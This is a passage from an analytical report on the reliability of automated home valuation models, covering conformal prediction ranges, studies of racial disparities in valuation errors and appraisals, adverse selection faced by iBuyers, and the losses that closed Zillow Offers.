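*Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market* (Hjort, Williams and Pensar, 2024) later covered sparser parts of Norway, using data from the same vendor as the Oslo study. Two of the three researchers were from the vendor and university behind that study. The data include 84,975 sales from 2015 in 286 municipalities. Oslo had 18,028 of the sales, but 167 municipalities had fewer than 100 each, and one had just ten.

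The researchers used a quarter of the sales for training, a quarter for testing and half for calibration. A municipality with ten sales therefore had about five for calibration, which is too few to set its own 90 percent range. Whatever the model, even a range as wide as the largest of five past errors contains the next price only 83 percent of the time on average, so a 90 percent range based on them would be overconfident.

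With nine or more sales, the guarantee holds again, but only on average across all possible calibration sets. A municipality with nine calibration sales has a one in ten chance of getting a range whose true coverage is below 77 percent. With 99 sales, true coverage usually stays within about 3 points of 90 percent.

To get around this, the researchers adapted a method that Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced for image recognition in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023). The adapted version groups municipalities with similar error distributions, even if they are far apart, and calibrates each group on its combined sales. Two university towns at opposite ends of the country might share a group.

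With the right number of groups, usually between 10 and 20, this method gave more even coverage than either national or purely local calibration. It also did better than grouping municipalities by location. The improvement was largest where sales were fewest. But the method has to use a municipality's own errors to choose its group, and two or three errors are very weak evidence of which group is right.

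Hjort and colleagues also found larger coverage gaps in municipalities with few sales, whichever calibration method they used. Much of this pattern must be chance, so it is weaker evidence of overconfidence in sparse regions than it appears. If a municipality has three test sales and its ranges have a true coverage of exactly 90 percent, the observed coverage can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. The gap is therefore at least 10 points, and it averages 14.6 points. With 25 test sales, chance alone still produces an average gap of 4.9 points.

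### Three months ahead in London

Lenders need price ranges for future sales. Bellotti (2017) tested such ranges for London in *Reliable region predictions for automated valuation models*, using 302,978 sales from 2013 to build ranges for 22,145 sales in April 2014. The three-month gap matches the delay before the UK's Land Registry publishes a sale.

London prices were rising by about 9 percent a year, so old and new sales were not exchangeable. Bellotti first adjusted the 2013 prices to the end of that year. For the months after that, he widened each price range to cover every growth rate that seemed plausible, from roughly zero to 7.6 percent.

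The resulting 90 percent ranges contained 90.6 percent of the prices. Without the allowance for uncertain growth, they contained 88.8 percent. That shortfall is small, but with so many sales it is far too large to be due to chance. It would presumably be larger in a market that turned suddenly.

The ranges were too wide to be much use. Their median width was 94.5 percent of the sale price, mainly because the data lacked basic features such as floor area. In one of the cases Bellotti presents as relatively precise, a terraced house that sold for £337,500 had a range of £190,921 to £347,183.

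The width of each range depended on the home's ten nearest neighbours, meaning the ten past sales with the most similar features:

half-width = γ × (spread of the neighbours' prices + a constant)

Here the calibration sales determine γ. If the neighbours sold for very different prices, the range is wide, which is a sensible warning. But the formula doesn't include how far away the neighbours are. A castle whose ten nearest neighbours are all ordinary houses with similar prices would get a narrow range, for the same reason that the trees in a forest give similar estimates for a 300-square-metre house. Bellotti reports coverage only for the whole test set, so the results can't show whether this happened.

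### Ranges without calibration

In *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions*, Bastos and Paquette (2024) tested price ranges with and without the calibration step. They trained quantile models on 8,249 San Francisco sales from 2020 to 2023 and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Target coverage | Actual coverage, uncalibrated | Actual coverage, calibrated | Median width, uncalibrated | Median width, calibrated |
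|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 70% | 26% of price | 35% of price |
| 80% | 66% | 80% | 33% of price | 45% of price |
| 90% | 78% | 90% | 45% of price | 62% of price |

The uncalibrated 90 percent ranges missed the price more than twice as often as they should have. A customer comparing two vendors would probably prefer the one with narrower ranges, even if those ranges are narrower only because they contain the actual price less often.

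Language models have the same problem. Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, asked GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3 to give 90 percent price ranges for homes in King County, Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. The ranges were consistently too narrow. These models were small or are now old, so current ones may do better, but a lender would still have to check their ranges against sale prices, as with any other AVM.

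### Large houses in San Francisco

Bastos and Paquette also divided the test homes into three equal groups by size, age and several other features, and measured how often the calibrated 90 percent ranges contained the actual price in each group.

| Feature | Coverage: lowest third | Middle third | Highest third | Median width: lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
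| House size | 93% | 92% | 85% | 64% | 59% | 64% |
| Age | 90% | 92% | 88% | 59% | 60% | 67% |
| Neighbourhood income | 92% | 90% | 88% | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Days on the market | 90% | 90% | 90% | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Homes in roughly their first year on the market were harder to value, and their price ranges were wider by the right amount. The oldest houses also got wider ranges, but not quite wide enough. Bastos and Paquette attribute the difficulty with old houses to renovations that the data don't record. This fits the missing-information view, which predicts that most of the scatter can be estimated from past errors.

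The ranges missed 15 percent of prices for the largest third of houses, instead of the intended 10 percent. They covered more than 90 percent of prices for small and medium-sized houses, which kept the average at 90 percent. This is the clearest example in these studies of ranges that had good coverage on average but too little for one group of houses.

A third of the market is too large a group to count as sparse, however. The shortfall in coverage might be spread evenly over all the large houses, or it might come mostly from a few of the very largest. If coverage were 90 percent for the rest of that third, it would have to be about 57 percent for the largest 5 percent of the city's houses. Splitting the group further by size would show which is the case.

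### How often has anyone shown overconfidence in sparse regions?

According to the extrapolation view, stated confidence will be too high where there are few or no similar sales. The housing studies support this view less than its popularity would suggest.

| Study | Where ranges were too narrow | Were sales sparse there? |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Some districts, with the standard method | No |
| Norwegian municipalities | Probably some small municipalities | Yes, but test sales were too |
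| London | The whole test set, when the ranges ignored uncertain price growth | No |
| San Francisco | The largest third of houses; all homes without calibration | Not overall |
| Language models in four markets | All four markets | Not specifically |

Each of these studies found some overconfidence, but none clearly showed that sparse sales made it worse, though the Norwegian study came closest. The best direct demonstration is an experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, which did not involve houses, in which a forest's trees agreed too much in regions without training data. For homes, the claim that sparse sales worsen overconfidence rests mainly on reasoning about how models extrapolate. That reasoning is strong for a house far outside the range of the sales, but much weaker for a village with eight sales of fairly ordinary homes.

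These studies also tested ranges that researchers built themselves, so they can't show how well commercial vendors' confidence scores work. A vendor may have better data, or may use a cruder method than any of the sixteen tested in Oslo.

The Norwegian data are probably enough to settle the question for small municipalities. The test sales from all 167 municipalities with fewer than 100 sales could be combined to calculate a single coverage figure, rather than measuring the gap in each one separately. If those municipalities averaged 40 sales each (a guess), there would be about 1,670 test sales, and the standard error would be only 0.7 percentage points. Coverage of 80 percent would then be strong evidence of overconfidence, while 90 percent would suggest that ranges can be reliable on average even where sales are few.

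## Why are percentage errors larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods?

Combining test sales from many small places gives a steadier accuracy figure, but only for the group of places the researcher chooses. In the US, the most disputed group is majority-Black neighbourhoods. Researchers at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, have reported since 2020 that AVMs make larger percentage errors there than in majority-white neighbourhoods. The vendor Veros reported in 2022 that its own AVM was no less accurate in minority communities. These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because the two sides measured different things.

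### The Urban Institute's studies

In the institute's first study, published in December 2020, Michael Neal and three colleagues compared AVM estimates with sale prices in Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, D.C. They expressed each error as a percentage of the price, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low. Brown and Engler report that the typical percentage error was about twice as large in majority-Black neighbourhoods as in majority-white ones. It also fluctuated more over time in majority-Black neighbourhoods, which would be expected if fewer homes sold there each year. MReport, a mortgage trade magazine, quotes Neal and his colleagues as warning that an AVM needs enough comparable sales in the area to be accurate.

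In a follow-up three months later, *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, Neal, Zhu and Young (2021) attributed the percentage gap to consistently lower sale prices in majority-Black neighbourhoods. In dollars, the errors were larger in majority-white neighbourhoods, according to the trade outlet DS News.

Differences in the homes' condition could also have caused the gap, since most AVMs have no data on it. *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022) therefore added ratings of each home's exterior. According to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*, the study covered Atlanta and Memphis and found a remaining gap of up to 5 percentage points, while critics of the study cite 3.5 points. Zhu, Neal and Young's 2024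 journal article, *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, reports that condition data and machine learning helped them measure the errors and their causes more accurately, but that errors were still larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

### What a $20,000 error means

A $20,000 error is 4 percent of a $500,000 price but 13 percent of a $150,000 one. An AVM that missed every price by $20,000 would have percentage errors more than three times as large in a neighbourhood of $150,000 homes as in one of $500,000 homes, regardless of the residents' race.

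Dollar errors tend to grow with price. If they grew in strict proportion, percentage errors would be the same at every price. Low prices can therefore explain the larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods only if part of the dollar error is a fixed sum.

Unrecorded repairs are a plausible source of such a sum. A new roof costs about as much on a cheap house as on an expensive one of the same size, so not knowing about the roof costs the model a similar number of dollars on both. If the fixed part is independent of the rest of the error, then

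percentage error = √((fixed error / price)² + proportional error²)

With a fixed error of $20,000 and a proportional error of 8 percent (invented figures), the typical error is about $44,700 (8.9 percent) on the $500,000 home and $23,300 (15.5 percent) on the $150,000 one. This matches both of the Urban Institute's early findings, with larger dollar errors in the expensive neighbourhood and much larger percentage errors in the cheap one. Low prices and missing information are therefore compatible explanations here, because the same missing information causes a larger percentage error on a cheaper home.

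Percentages are also the right measure for many borrowers. If a lender offers 80 percent of the price or the valuation, whichever is lower, and the valuation is $20,000 too low, both buyers have to find another $16,000. That raises the down payment on the $500,000 home by 16 percent, from $100,000 to $116,000, but it raises the down payment on the $150,000 home by about 53 percent, from $30,000 to $46,000.

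### Formerly redlined areas of Atlanta

In the 1930s, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, mapped more than 200 US cities and graded each neighbourhood by lending risk, partly according to the race of its residents. The maps showed the lowest grade, "Hazardous", in red. In *To Err Is Automated*, Neal, Perry and Zhu compared Atlanta's map with the city's single-family home sales in 2018. Majority-Black neighbourhoods accounted for 76.9 percent of the sales in areas once graded "Hazardous" and none of the sales in areas once graded "Best".

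| Atlanta neighbourhoods | AVM error as a share of price |
|---|---|
| Majority-white | 12.5% |
| Majority-Black | 31.1% |
| Majority-Black and formerly redlined | 43.1% |

The researchers then asked how much of this came from low prices. They first estimated how redlining and neighbourhood race relate to home prices. They then compared AVM errors among homes with the same price and other characteristics, and found that errors were still 5.7 percentage points larger in formerly redlined areas. On a home that sold for $148,296, that is an extra error of $8,453.

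This is the best evidence that low prices don't explain everything, but the result depends on how the regression handles price. A fixed $20,000 error is 20 percent of a $100,000 price, 10 percent of $200,000 and 5 percent of $400,000, so the percentage error falls steeply at first and then levels off as prices rise. A straight line fitted to that curve is too low for the cheapest homes. If the regression used a straight line to adjust for price, some of the effect of very low prices could be mistaken for an effect of redlining.

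The raw errors in the table are also surprisingly high. They are probably averages, which a few extreme errors can raise sharply. Suppose that, out of 100 homes, 95 have errors of 12 percent and the other five are wrecks that the AVM valued at $200,000 but sold for $30,000. The average error is then about 40 percent, while the median is 12 percent. The 43.1 percent error in redlined areas could therefore mean that the AVM values most homes there badly, or that it greatly misvalues a few.

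### Fifty ZIP codes in Chicago

Veros's economists Reena Agrawal and Eric Fox tested the company's AVM on homes that sold in Chicago in December 2021, using estimates from immediately before each sale. The homes were in 50 ZIP codes that ranged from under 1 percent to over 95 percent Black. Veros later sent the study to US regulators in a letter from its chief executive, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models 2023* (Bozorgi, 2023).

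Agrawal and Fox calculated the median absolute percentage error for each ZIP code, which was 2.4 percent in the middle ZIP code and 4.0 percent in the worst. They then regressed this error on the area's racial make-up, the age and size of its homes, the share standing vacant and the share sold that year. A ZIP code's Black share made almost no difference. The estimated median error was 0.03 points lower with only Black residents than with none, and the reported significance level implies a margin of roughly half a point either way. The study therefore had enough data to rule out a gap of 3.5 or 5 points in the median, at least with the other factors held constant.

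The share of homes that the AVM overvalued by more than 15 percent rose from 5.7 percent in ZIP codes with no Black residents to 7.1 percent in those that were half Black. If the trend is linear, the share would be about 8.4 percent where 95 percent of residents are Black. The link between the Black share of residents and overvaluation of this size was highly statistically significant, but the link with undervaluation of more than 15 percent was not significant.

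Agrawal and Fox describe the changes in overvaluation as small and conclude that there is no evidence of racial bias. They looked for undervalued homes in minority areas and overvalued homes in white ones, and found neither. But their results also show that this AVM overvalues more homes in Black ZIP codes, which is useful to a lender who wants to know where large errors are most common.

### Why the studies disagree

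| | Urban Institute, 2022 | Atlanta redlining study | Veros, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Atlanta and Memphis | Atlanta | 50 Chicago ZIP codes |
| AVM | Unnamed | Unnamed | Veros's own |
| Main measure | Error as a share of price | Error as a share of price | Median error per ZIP code; share of homes off by more than 15% |
| Held constant | Exterior condition, among other things | Price, among other things | Sales rate, vacancy, age and size of homes |
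| Result | Errors 3.5 to 5 points larger in majority-Black areas | Errors 5.7 points larger in redlined areas | No racial gap in the median; more overvaluation in Black areas |

Agrawal told National Mortgage News that the results could differ because the studies used different models. This is possible because AVMs vary widely. The choice of city probably matters less, since Veros later extended its test to Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia and again reported no evidence of bias. According to GlobeSt, a property news site, the larger study looked at homes that the AVM under- or overvalued by more than 15 percent. A few extreme errors can dominate an average, but they would barely affect that measure.

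The controls may matter even more. In the Chicago regression, only the share of homes sold during the year clearly predicted the median error. Going from the lowest share (1.2 percent) to the highest (18.3 percent) lowers the predicted median error by about 0.9 percentage points. This is a large effect for a model with a typical error of 2.4 percent, and it supports the thin-data explanation.

Controlling for the sales rate also changes what the result for race means. Suppose the AVM is less accurate in Black ZIP codes because homes there sell less often. The regression would then attribute the extra error to the sales rate and show no effect of race, even though owners in Black ZIP codes got worse estimates. The control is reasonable when testing whether race itself matters, but it can hide a gap that owners experience. Agrawal and Fox could settle this by publishing the median errors for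 majority-Black and majority-white ZIP codes without any controls.

Veros's AVM combines several models, and when their estimates differ widely it returns either no value or one with a low confidence score. If this happens more often in Black neighbourhoods, the homes there that are hardest to value drop out of the comparison. The study does not report hit rates (the share of homes that receive a value) by neighbourhood.

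Finally, Veros's typical error of 2.4 percent is close to Zillow's for homes with an asking price, and about a third of Zillow's for homes without one. Veros draws on listing databases, so asking prices may have influenced its estimates. If they did, the gap could be larger for owners who refinance, because their homes usually have no asking price.

Veros's second study, from 2023, is less relevant to the Atlanta result than it looks. Agrawal and Fox compared the AVM's estimates on either side of four redlining boundaries in Los Angeles. At one of them, the median estimate was $1,708,000 on the better-graded side and $1,721,000 on the formerly redlined side, and location made no significant difference after they allowed for the homes' features. But they didn't compare the estimates with sale prices, so the study can't show whether the AVM was equally accurate on both sides. The AVM also takes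 comparable sales from both sides of a boundary, which would make nearby estimates similar in any case.

A finding from Los Angeles helps explain the larger percentage errors in Atlanta's majority-Black neighbourhoods. Agrawal and Fox report that homes in redlined areas typically vary more in quality and condition, and that their AVM has no data on the condition of individual homes. Such an AVM should make larger errors where condition varies more.

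### The American Enterprise Institute's objections

Pinto and Peter of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), who criticised Brookings' work on home prices, also give reasons to doubt that race explains the Urban Institute's gap. In *A Response to the Recommendations of the PAVE Working Group* (2022), they point out that a property's exterior condition can differ a lot from its interior condition. They reviewed 20 Chicago properties with high tax assessments relative to their sale prices. Of the detached houses among them, 80 percent had some abnormality, and in some cases only the listing or its photos revealed it.

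This objection is strong. The ruined interior is one of the explanations for home E, and an exterior rating would not reveal it. The objection also fits the excess of overvalued homes in Chicago's Black ZIP codes, because a model that assumes average condition overvalues run-down homes. But even if every extra error came from unseen kitchens and bathrooms, lenders would still get worse estimates in majority-Black neighbourhoods, and the owner of a renovated house there would still get a valuation that is too low.

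Pinto and Peter's other objection is that first-time buyers are more common in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. These buyers tend to overbid by about $3,000, or 1 percent of the price. They also receive more concessions from sellers, such as help with closing costs, which can be worth up to 3 percent. Overbidding and concessions could both raise the recorded price above the AVM's estimate.

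Overpayment by first-time buyers seems too small to explain the gap. Suppose they make up 20 percentage points more of the market in majority-Black neighbourhoods (an invented figure) and each pays 4 percent too much. These extra buyers would raise average prices there by 0.8 percent, while the error gap is at least 3.5 points. Overpayment wouldn't explain the direction of the errors in Chicago either, because it would make an AVM's estimates look too low. Brookings also cites Freddie Mac economists who found no meaningful racial difference in what buyers paid for recently sold homes of similar quality.

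The Urban Institute researchers don't claim to have found the cause. They said that identifying it would take better data and more modelling work. HouseCanary published a rebuttal of their research, but Brown and Engler still consider the institute's reports the best public analyses of the subject.

Pinto and Peter sensibly propose adding interior condition ratings and data on buyers to the Urban Institute's comparison to see how much of the gap remains. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could do this because they hold data on buyers and millions of appraisals with interior condition ratings.

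### Large errors, low estimates and low prices

The word "bias" covers several different problems in this dispute. Take three invented neighbourhoods in which an AVM values four homes each.

| Neighbourhood | Errors on the four homes | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | +20%, −20%, +15%, −15% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Southside | −5%, −5%, −5%, −5% | −5% | 5% |
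| Eastside, where discrimination has lowered every price by 23% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Urban Institute's measure would identify Northside as the problem, because estimates there are unreliable, though not too low on average, while a study of undervaluation would identify Southside, even though its estimates are much more accurate than Northside's. Neither would show a problem in Eastside, where owners may have lost the most.

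For AVMs, the evidence points mainly to the Northside problem. Engler and Brown write that AVMs overvalue homes in communities of colour as often as they undervalue them, and argue that this roughly halves the harm from undervaluation. This seems to understate the harm, because overvaluation can leave an owner with a loan larger than the home is worth, and it raises the bill when used to assess property tax. RAND, a US research organisation, found significant racial disparities in property tax assessments, with relatively higher tax burdens for minority homeowners in some areas.

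Depressed prices alone can also raise the percentage error. If discrimination lowers a home's price from $300,000 to $231,000, a $20,000 error grows from 6.7 to 8.7 percent of the price. Controlling for price, as the Atlanta study did, removes this part of the gap from the comparison, even though discrimination may have caused it.

AEI and Brookings still disagree about how much prices are depressed. According to American Banker's *In debate over appraisal bias, rival researchers clash over key data*, AEI says that controlling for credit risk reduces the unexplained gap to 0.3 percent. AEI also found that price gaps between richer and poorer areas are at least as large in places where nearly everyone is white. Brookings answers that an effect of class doesn't rule out an effect of race. When its researchers added income and education to their model, the gap shrank to 3 percent in Hispanic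 neighbourhoods but was still 23 percent in Black ones.

### How often appraisers come in low

Human appraisers tend to err low in Black neighbourhoods, as in Southside. In Freddie Mac's data on more than 12 million purchases, appraisals were below the contract price for 7.4 percent of homes in majority-white neighbourhoods, 12.5 percent in majority-Black ones and 15.5 percent in majority-Hispanic ones.

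In *Evidence of Racial Bias in Home Appraisals in the Baltimore Metropolitan Area*, Goldstein and Kim (2025) found a similar pattern using public appraisal data from 2013 to 2022. In Baltimore City, low appraisals were almost twice as likely in predominantly non-white, non-Hispanic neighbourhoods (usually Black neighbourhoods) as in white ones. The gap has narrowed somewhat in recent years. The neighbourhood data leave out government-insured loans, which made up 38 percent of the city's home purchase mortgages in 2022 and are more common among borrowers of colour. Goldstein and Kim think the data may therefore understate the problem.

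These comparisons control for little besides location. *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), controls for much more. It uses 7.5 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2019, of which 8.3 percent were low. Without controls, low appraisals were about 65 percent more likely in a neighbourhood where half the residents were African American than in one with no African American residents.

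The researchers then controlled for the home's features and condition, the comparable sales the appraiser chose, local incomes and education, price trends, and who the appraiser was. The difference fell to 23 percent. Neighbourhood characteristics accounted for about half of the reduction, and differences between appraisers for more than a quarter.

An unrecorded feature of the neighbourhood could still explain the remaining 23 percent. To reduce that risk, the researchers used only the part of each neighbourhood's current racial make-up that its 1970 make-up predicts. They reasoned that patterns of segregation last for generations, while things an appraiser might notice but not record, such as a street's decline, change faster. This method gives an increase of 13 percent. It fails if neighbourhoods that were Black in 1970 still share a disadvantage that affects appraisals but is missing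 from the data, which is plausible.

In 2023, Peter and Pinto of AEI compared appraisals for people of colour with those for white people in the same areas and found little or no difference, according to MReport. This doesn't contradict the FHFA paper. If appraisers undervalue every home in a Black neighbourhood, its white and Black residents are affected alike, so comparing their appraisals wouldn't reveal the undervaluation.

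An appraiser can also react to the owner. Nathan Connolly and Shani Mott, a Black couple in Baltimore, had their home appraised in 2021 to refinance their mortgage. Goldstein and Kim recount that a second appraiser valued it nearly $300,000 higher after the couple removed their family photos and a white colleague stood in for them. The lender settled their lawsuit without admitting discrimination. Such cases usually involve refinancing, where the appraiser is likely to meet the owner. In a purchase, the appraiser rarely meets the buyer or seller but always sees the neighbourhood.

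None of these rates can be compared directly with an AVM's, because appraisers usually know the contract price. An unbiased AVM without access to that price would give a lower value about half the time.

### Does scarce information explain the gap?

To see when race matters, Grodzicki and colleagues split the appraisals in the FHFA paper by how much the appraiser could know about the neighbourhood. The table shows how much more common low appraisals were in neighbourhoods where half the residents were African American than in those with no African American residents.

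| Comparison | Less information or experience | More information or experience |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisals in the neighbourhood in the previous quarter | 1.25 points | 0.4 points |
| Appraiser's previous work in the neighbourhood | 1.25 points | 0.5 points |
| Appraiser's previous work anywhere | 1.2 points | 1.05 points |

The differences of 0.4 and 0.5 points are too small to distinguish from zero. So the effect of race largely disappeared where appraisers had worked before or where many recent appraisals were available, while general experience made little difference. The researchers see this as a sign of statistical discrimination, the use of a group's average in place of missing information about an individual case. An appraiser who disliked Black neighbourhoods would presumably keep undervaluing homes there after several visits.

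This supports part of the thin-data explanation. Appraisers' valuations seem to depend more on a general belief when local information is scarce, much as a Gaussian process reverts to its average far from any sales.

The parallel with AVMs is limited because the paper measures how often appraisers' valuations come in low, while the Urban Institute's gap concerns the size of a model's errors in either direction. Where local sales are few, a model may also rely on sales from more expensive areas and overvalue homes, while an appraiser tends to undervalue them. The overvaluation in Chicago's Black ZIP codes is consistent with this, but run-down interiors would have the same effect.

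The thin-data explanation also works only if majority-Black neighbourhoods have fewer useful sales, and none of the AVM studies shows that they do. Atlanta and Memphis are large cities, and many of their Black neighbourhoods may have plenty of sales. If so, varied condition and low prices are more likely to explain most of the gap. As with Frankston, having many sales wouldn't help much if the homes differ in ways nobody records.

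The FHFA's method would also work for AVMs. A vendor could take homes in the same price range, group them by the number of sales within half a mile over the past year, and compare errors in majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods within each group. If the gap appeared only among homes with few nearby sales, that would suggest thin data is the cause. If it was just as large among homes with fifty nearby sales, that would suggest the models are missing information, and adding interior condition ratings for those homes should shrink it.

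## What happens when money is staked on the estimates

A company that buys homes at its own estimates loses money when those estimates are bad, while a vendor can publish bad estimates without loss. The company's results are therefore a harder test of the models. Good average accuracy is enough for such a company only if owners accept its low offers as readily as its high ones, so that what it saves on some of the thousands of homes it buys offsets what it overpays on others.

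### Owners accept the high offers

Economists call this problem adverse selection: the side that knows more about what is for sale accepts only the deals that favour it. Suppose a company offers exactly what its AVM estimates, and the AVM's percentage errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Owners who know what their homes would fetch accept any higher offer and refuse the rest. The company then buys only homes it has overvalued, and

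average overpayment = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × σ

If σ is 8 percent, the company overpays by 6.4 percent on average. In a sparse segment where σ is 15 percent, it overpays by 12 percent. The AVM's average signed error over all homes is zero in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would show no bias.

If owners accept only offers above their home's value, every purchase loses money, however far below the estimate the business bids. To make a profit, the business needs owners who will take less than the market price in return for a quick, certain sale. The last two rows of the table assume that every owner would give up 5 percent for this, and they exclude repairs and other costs.

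| | Ordinary segment | Sparse segment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the AVM's errors | 8% | 15% |
| Average overpayment if owners know the value | 6.4% | 12.0% |
| Average overpayment if owners' own guesses are as noisy as the AVM's | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| Discount the company needs to break even | 9.5% | 41% |
| Owners who accept at that discount | 29% | Under 1% |

The errors in the sparse segment are less than twice as large, but the company can buy almost nothing there without losing money.

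Adverse selection also requires the owner to know something that the AVM's estimate doesn't take into account. If the same unsuitable comparable sale distorts both the AVM's estimate and the owner's, the owner can't tell a high offer from a low one. But the owner knows when the interior is ruined, even if the AVM has no data on it. Missing information about a house therefore leads to adverse selection more directly than sparse sales data does, although the owner of a 300-square-metre house can always ask a local agent what it would fetch.

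### Which homes algorithmic buyers avoid

Companies that make quick cash offers by algorithm are called iBuyers. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied about 6,000 iBuyer purchases between 2013 and 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The iBuyers paid 3.6 percent less than other buyers paid for similar homes in the same ZIP code and quarter, and resold them for 1.6 percent more than other sellers received. That left a gross margin of about 5 percent, before staff, repairs and interest. In the bell-curve example, an iBuyer using an AVM whose errors had a standard deviation of only 5 percent would lose 4 percent to selection, which is most of that margin.

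To find out which homes iBuyers avoid, the researchers fitted a simple price regression to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed. They then identified the features associated with large pricing errors, such as a large lot. They used those features to predict the pricing error for each home sold from 2013 on, and checked which of those homes iBuyers had bought.

Within the same ZIP code and quarter, a home with a predicted error 10 points higher was 0.79 percentage points less likely to be sold to an iBuyer. That difference is large relative to iBuyers' share of all home sales, which was about 0.6 percent. They bought none of the 25 percent of homes that were hardest to price, and among the homes they did buy, they earned the lowest returns on those that were harder to price. Gregor Matvos, one of the researchers, told the radio reporters Vanek Smith and Ma that iBuyers stick to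 "houses that you can price pretty darn well using a computer algorithm".

This is good evidence that companies with their own money at stake don't trust AVMs everywhere, but weaker evidence that sparse sales are the reason. Buchak and colleagues mostly blame things that are hard to record, such as a view or a neglected house next door. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, trace the problem to speed. A fast offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so the company has to rely on what the seller reports.

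iBuyers also avoid homes that sell slowly, whether or not they are easy to price. An iBuyer's house stands empty until it sells, so a leaking roof can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Places with few sales tend to have both problems, and an iBuyer might stay away from them even if its estimates there were perfect.

A simulation in the same study suggests that iBuyers have little room for error. In a housing market model fitted to the data, iBuyers made about 5 percent of sales. When the researchers removed the iBuyers' ability to tell good homes from bad ones with the same recorded features, that share fell to just above 1 percent. Taking ten more days per purchase, with no gain in accuracy, cut it to below 1 percent, so slower inspections would not solve the problem. Tomasz Piskorski, another of the researchers, writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above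 5 percent of a home's value can be enough to make an iBuyer's market share collapse. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about sellers, but they are consistent with the simple calculation above.

### The end of Zillow Offers

Zillow began buying homes in 2018 through Zillow Offers. On an earnings call, Zillow (2021) told investors that it had planned to earn a small, steady margin without betting on the market, which required forecasting prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Its return on the homes it sold was 5.8 percent in the second quarter of 2021, but by November it expected a loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth quarter.

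According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. On 2 November it announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow (2021) also wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet taken over. According to RISMedia (2021), Zillow had around 9,800 homes and another 8,200 under contract.

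The write-down comes to about $31,000 per home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the write-down was nearly 8 percent of that price. But the valuation error was probably smaller, because accounting rules also count selling costs in the write-down. Suppose Zillow paid $400,000 for a home that it now expects to sell for $390,000, with $20,000 in selling costs. The write-down would be $30,000, although Zillow overpaid by only $10,000, or 2.6 percent of the expected sale price.

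The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021. Zillow's 2021 *Form 10-K* gives the Zestimate's median error as 7.26 percent for homes off the market, almost exactly what it was in August 2026. Readers could not have inferred the losses from this figure, because it measures how well the Zestimate matches a home's current price, and Zillow Offers needed to know the price several months later.

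### Why did Zillow lose money?

Zillow mainly blames its poor forecasts of price movements. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, said on the call that the forecasts had not kept up with the rapid price rises in the first half of 2021. Zillow then decided to buy faster. In the second half, prices rose much more slowly, and Zillow paid more for homes than it could resell them for.

A market-wide error like this doesn't average out over many purchases. If a forecast is 4 percent too high for the whole market, the average error over 9,680 homes is still 4 percent. If each home's error were independent, with a standard deviation of 8 percent, the average would typically be off by less than 0.1 percent.

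The fourth-quarter results also fit this explanation, because Zillow's price forecasts were now too low instead of too high. Zillow (2022) told shareholders that resale prices had beaten its expectations, so it wrote down only $93 million that quarter instead of the $240 million or more it had predicted.

Adverse selection probably made things worse, though the evidence is indirect. Only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it. Owners may have been picking out the overestimates, but low offers would also explain that rate. Buchak and colleagues argue that conditions in 2021 favored adverse selection. In June of that year, the typical listing found a buyer within 30 days in about 67 percent of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5 percent a year earlier. Owners who can sell that quickly have little reason to take a discount, so the offers they accept are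 more likely to be too high. Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about why Zillow kept expanding, but note that other iBuyers seem to have cut their purchases late that year.

Selection alone can't explain the swing, because Zillow had been making money on its homes a few months before. But selection does make a forecasting error more expensive. In the bell-curve example, 31 percent of owners get an offer above their home's value if the AVM runs 4 percent too low across the market, and 69 percent do if it runs 4 percent too high. The company therefore buys more than twice as many homes when its estimates are too high as when they are too low.

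Zillow could measure this selection directly. Many of the owners who refused its offers must have sold to someone else, and most of those prices are public. If, after adjusting for market movements, the refused homes sold for more than Zillow had estimated and the homes it bought resold for less, then owners were accepting its offers more often when its estimates were too high.

The third explanation is a shortage of workers to renovate the homes. This was the first reason Zillow gave, when it stopped taking on new homes in October. The backlog kept homes on Zillow's books for longer, which raised costs and exposed the company to further price changes, but it doesn't explain why Zillow had paid too much for them. Barton, the chief executive, said on the call that Zillow could have fixed its operations and, in most markets, its forecasts. He would not accept the amount of capital at risk if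 the business grew to ten or twenty times its size.

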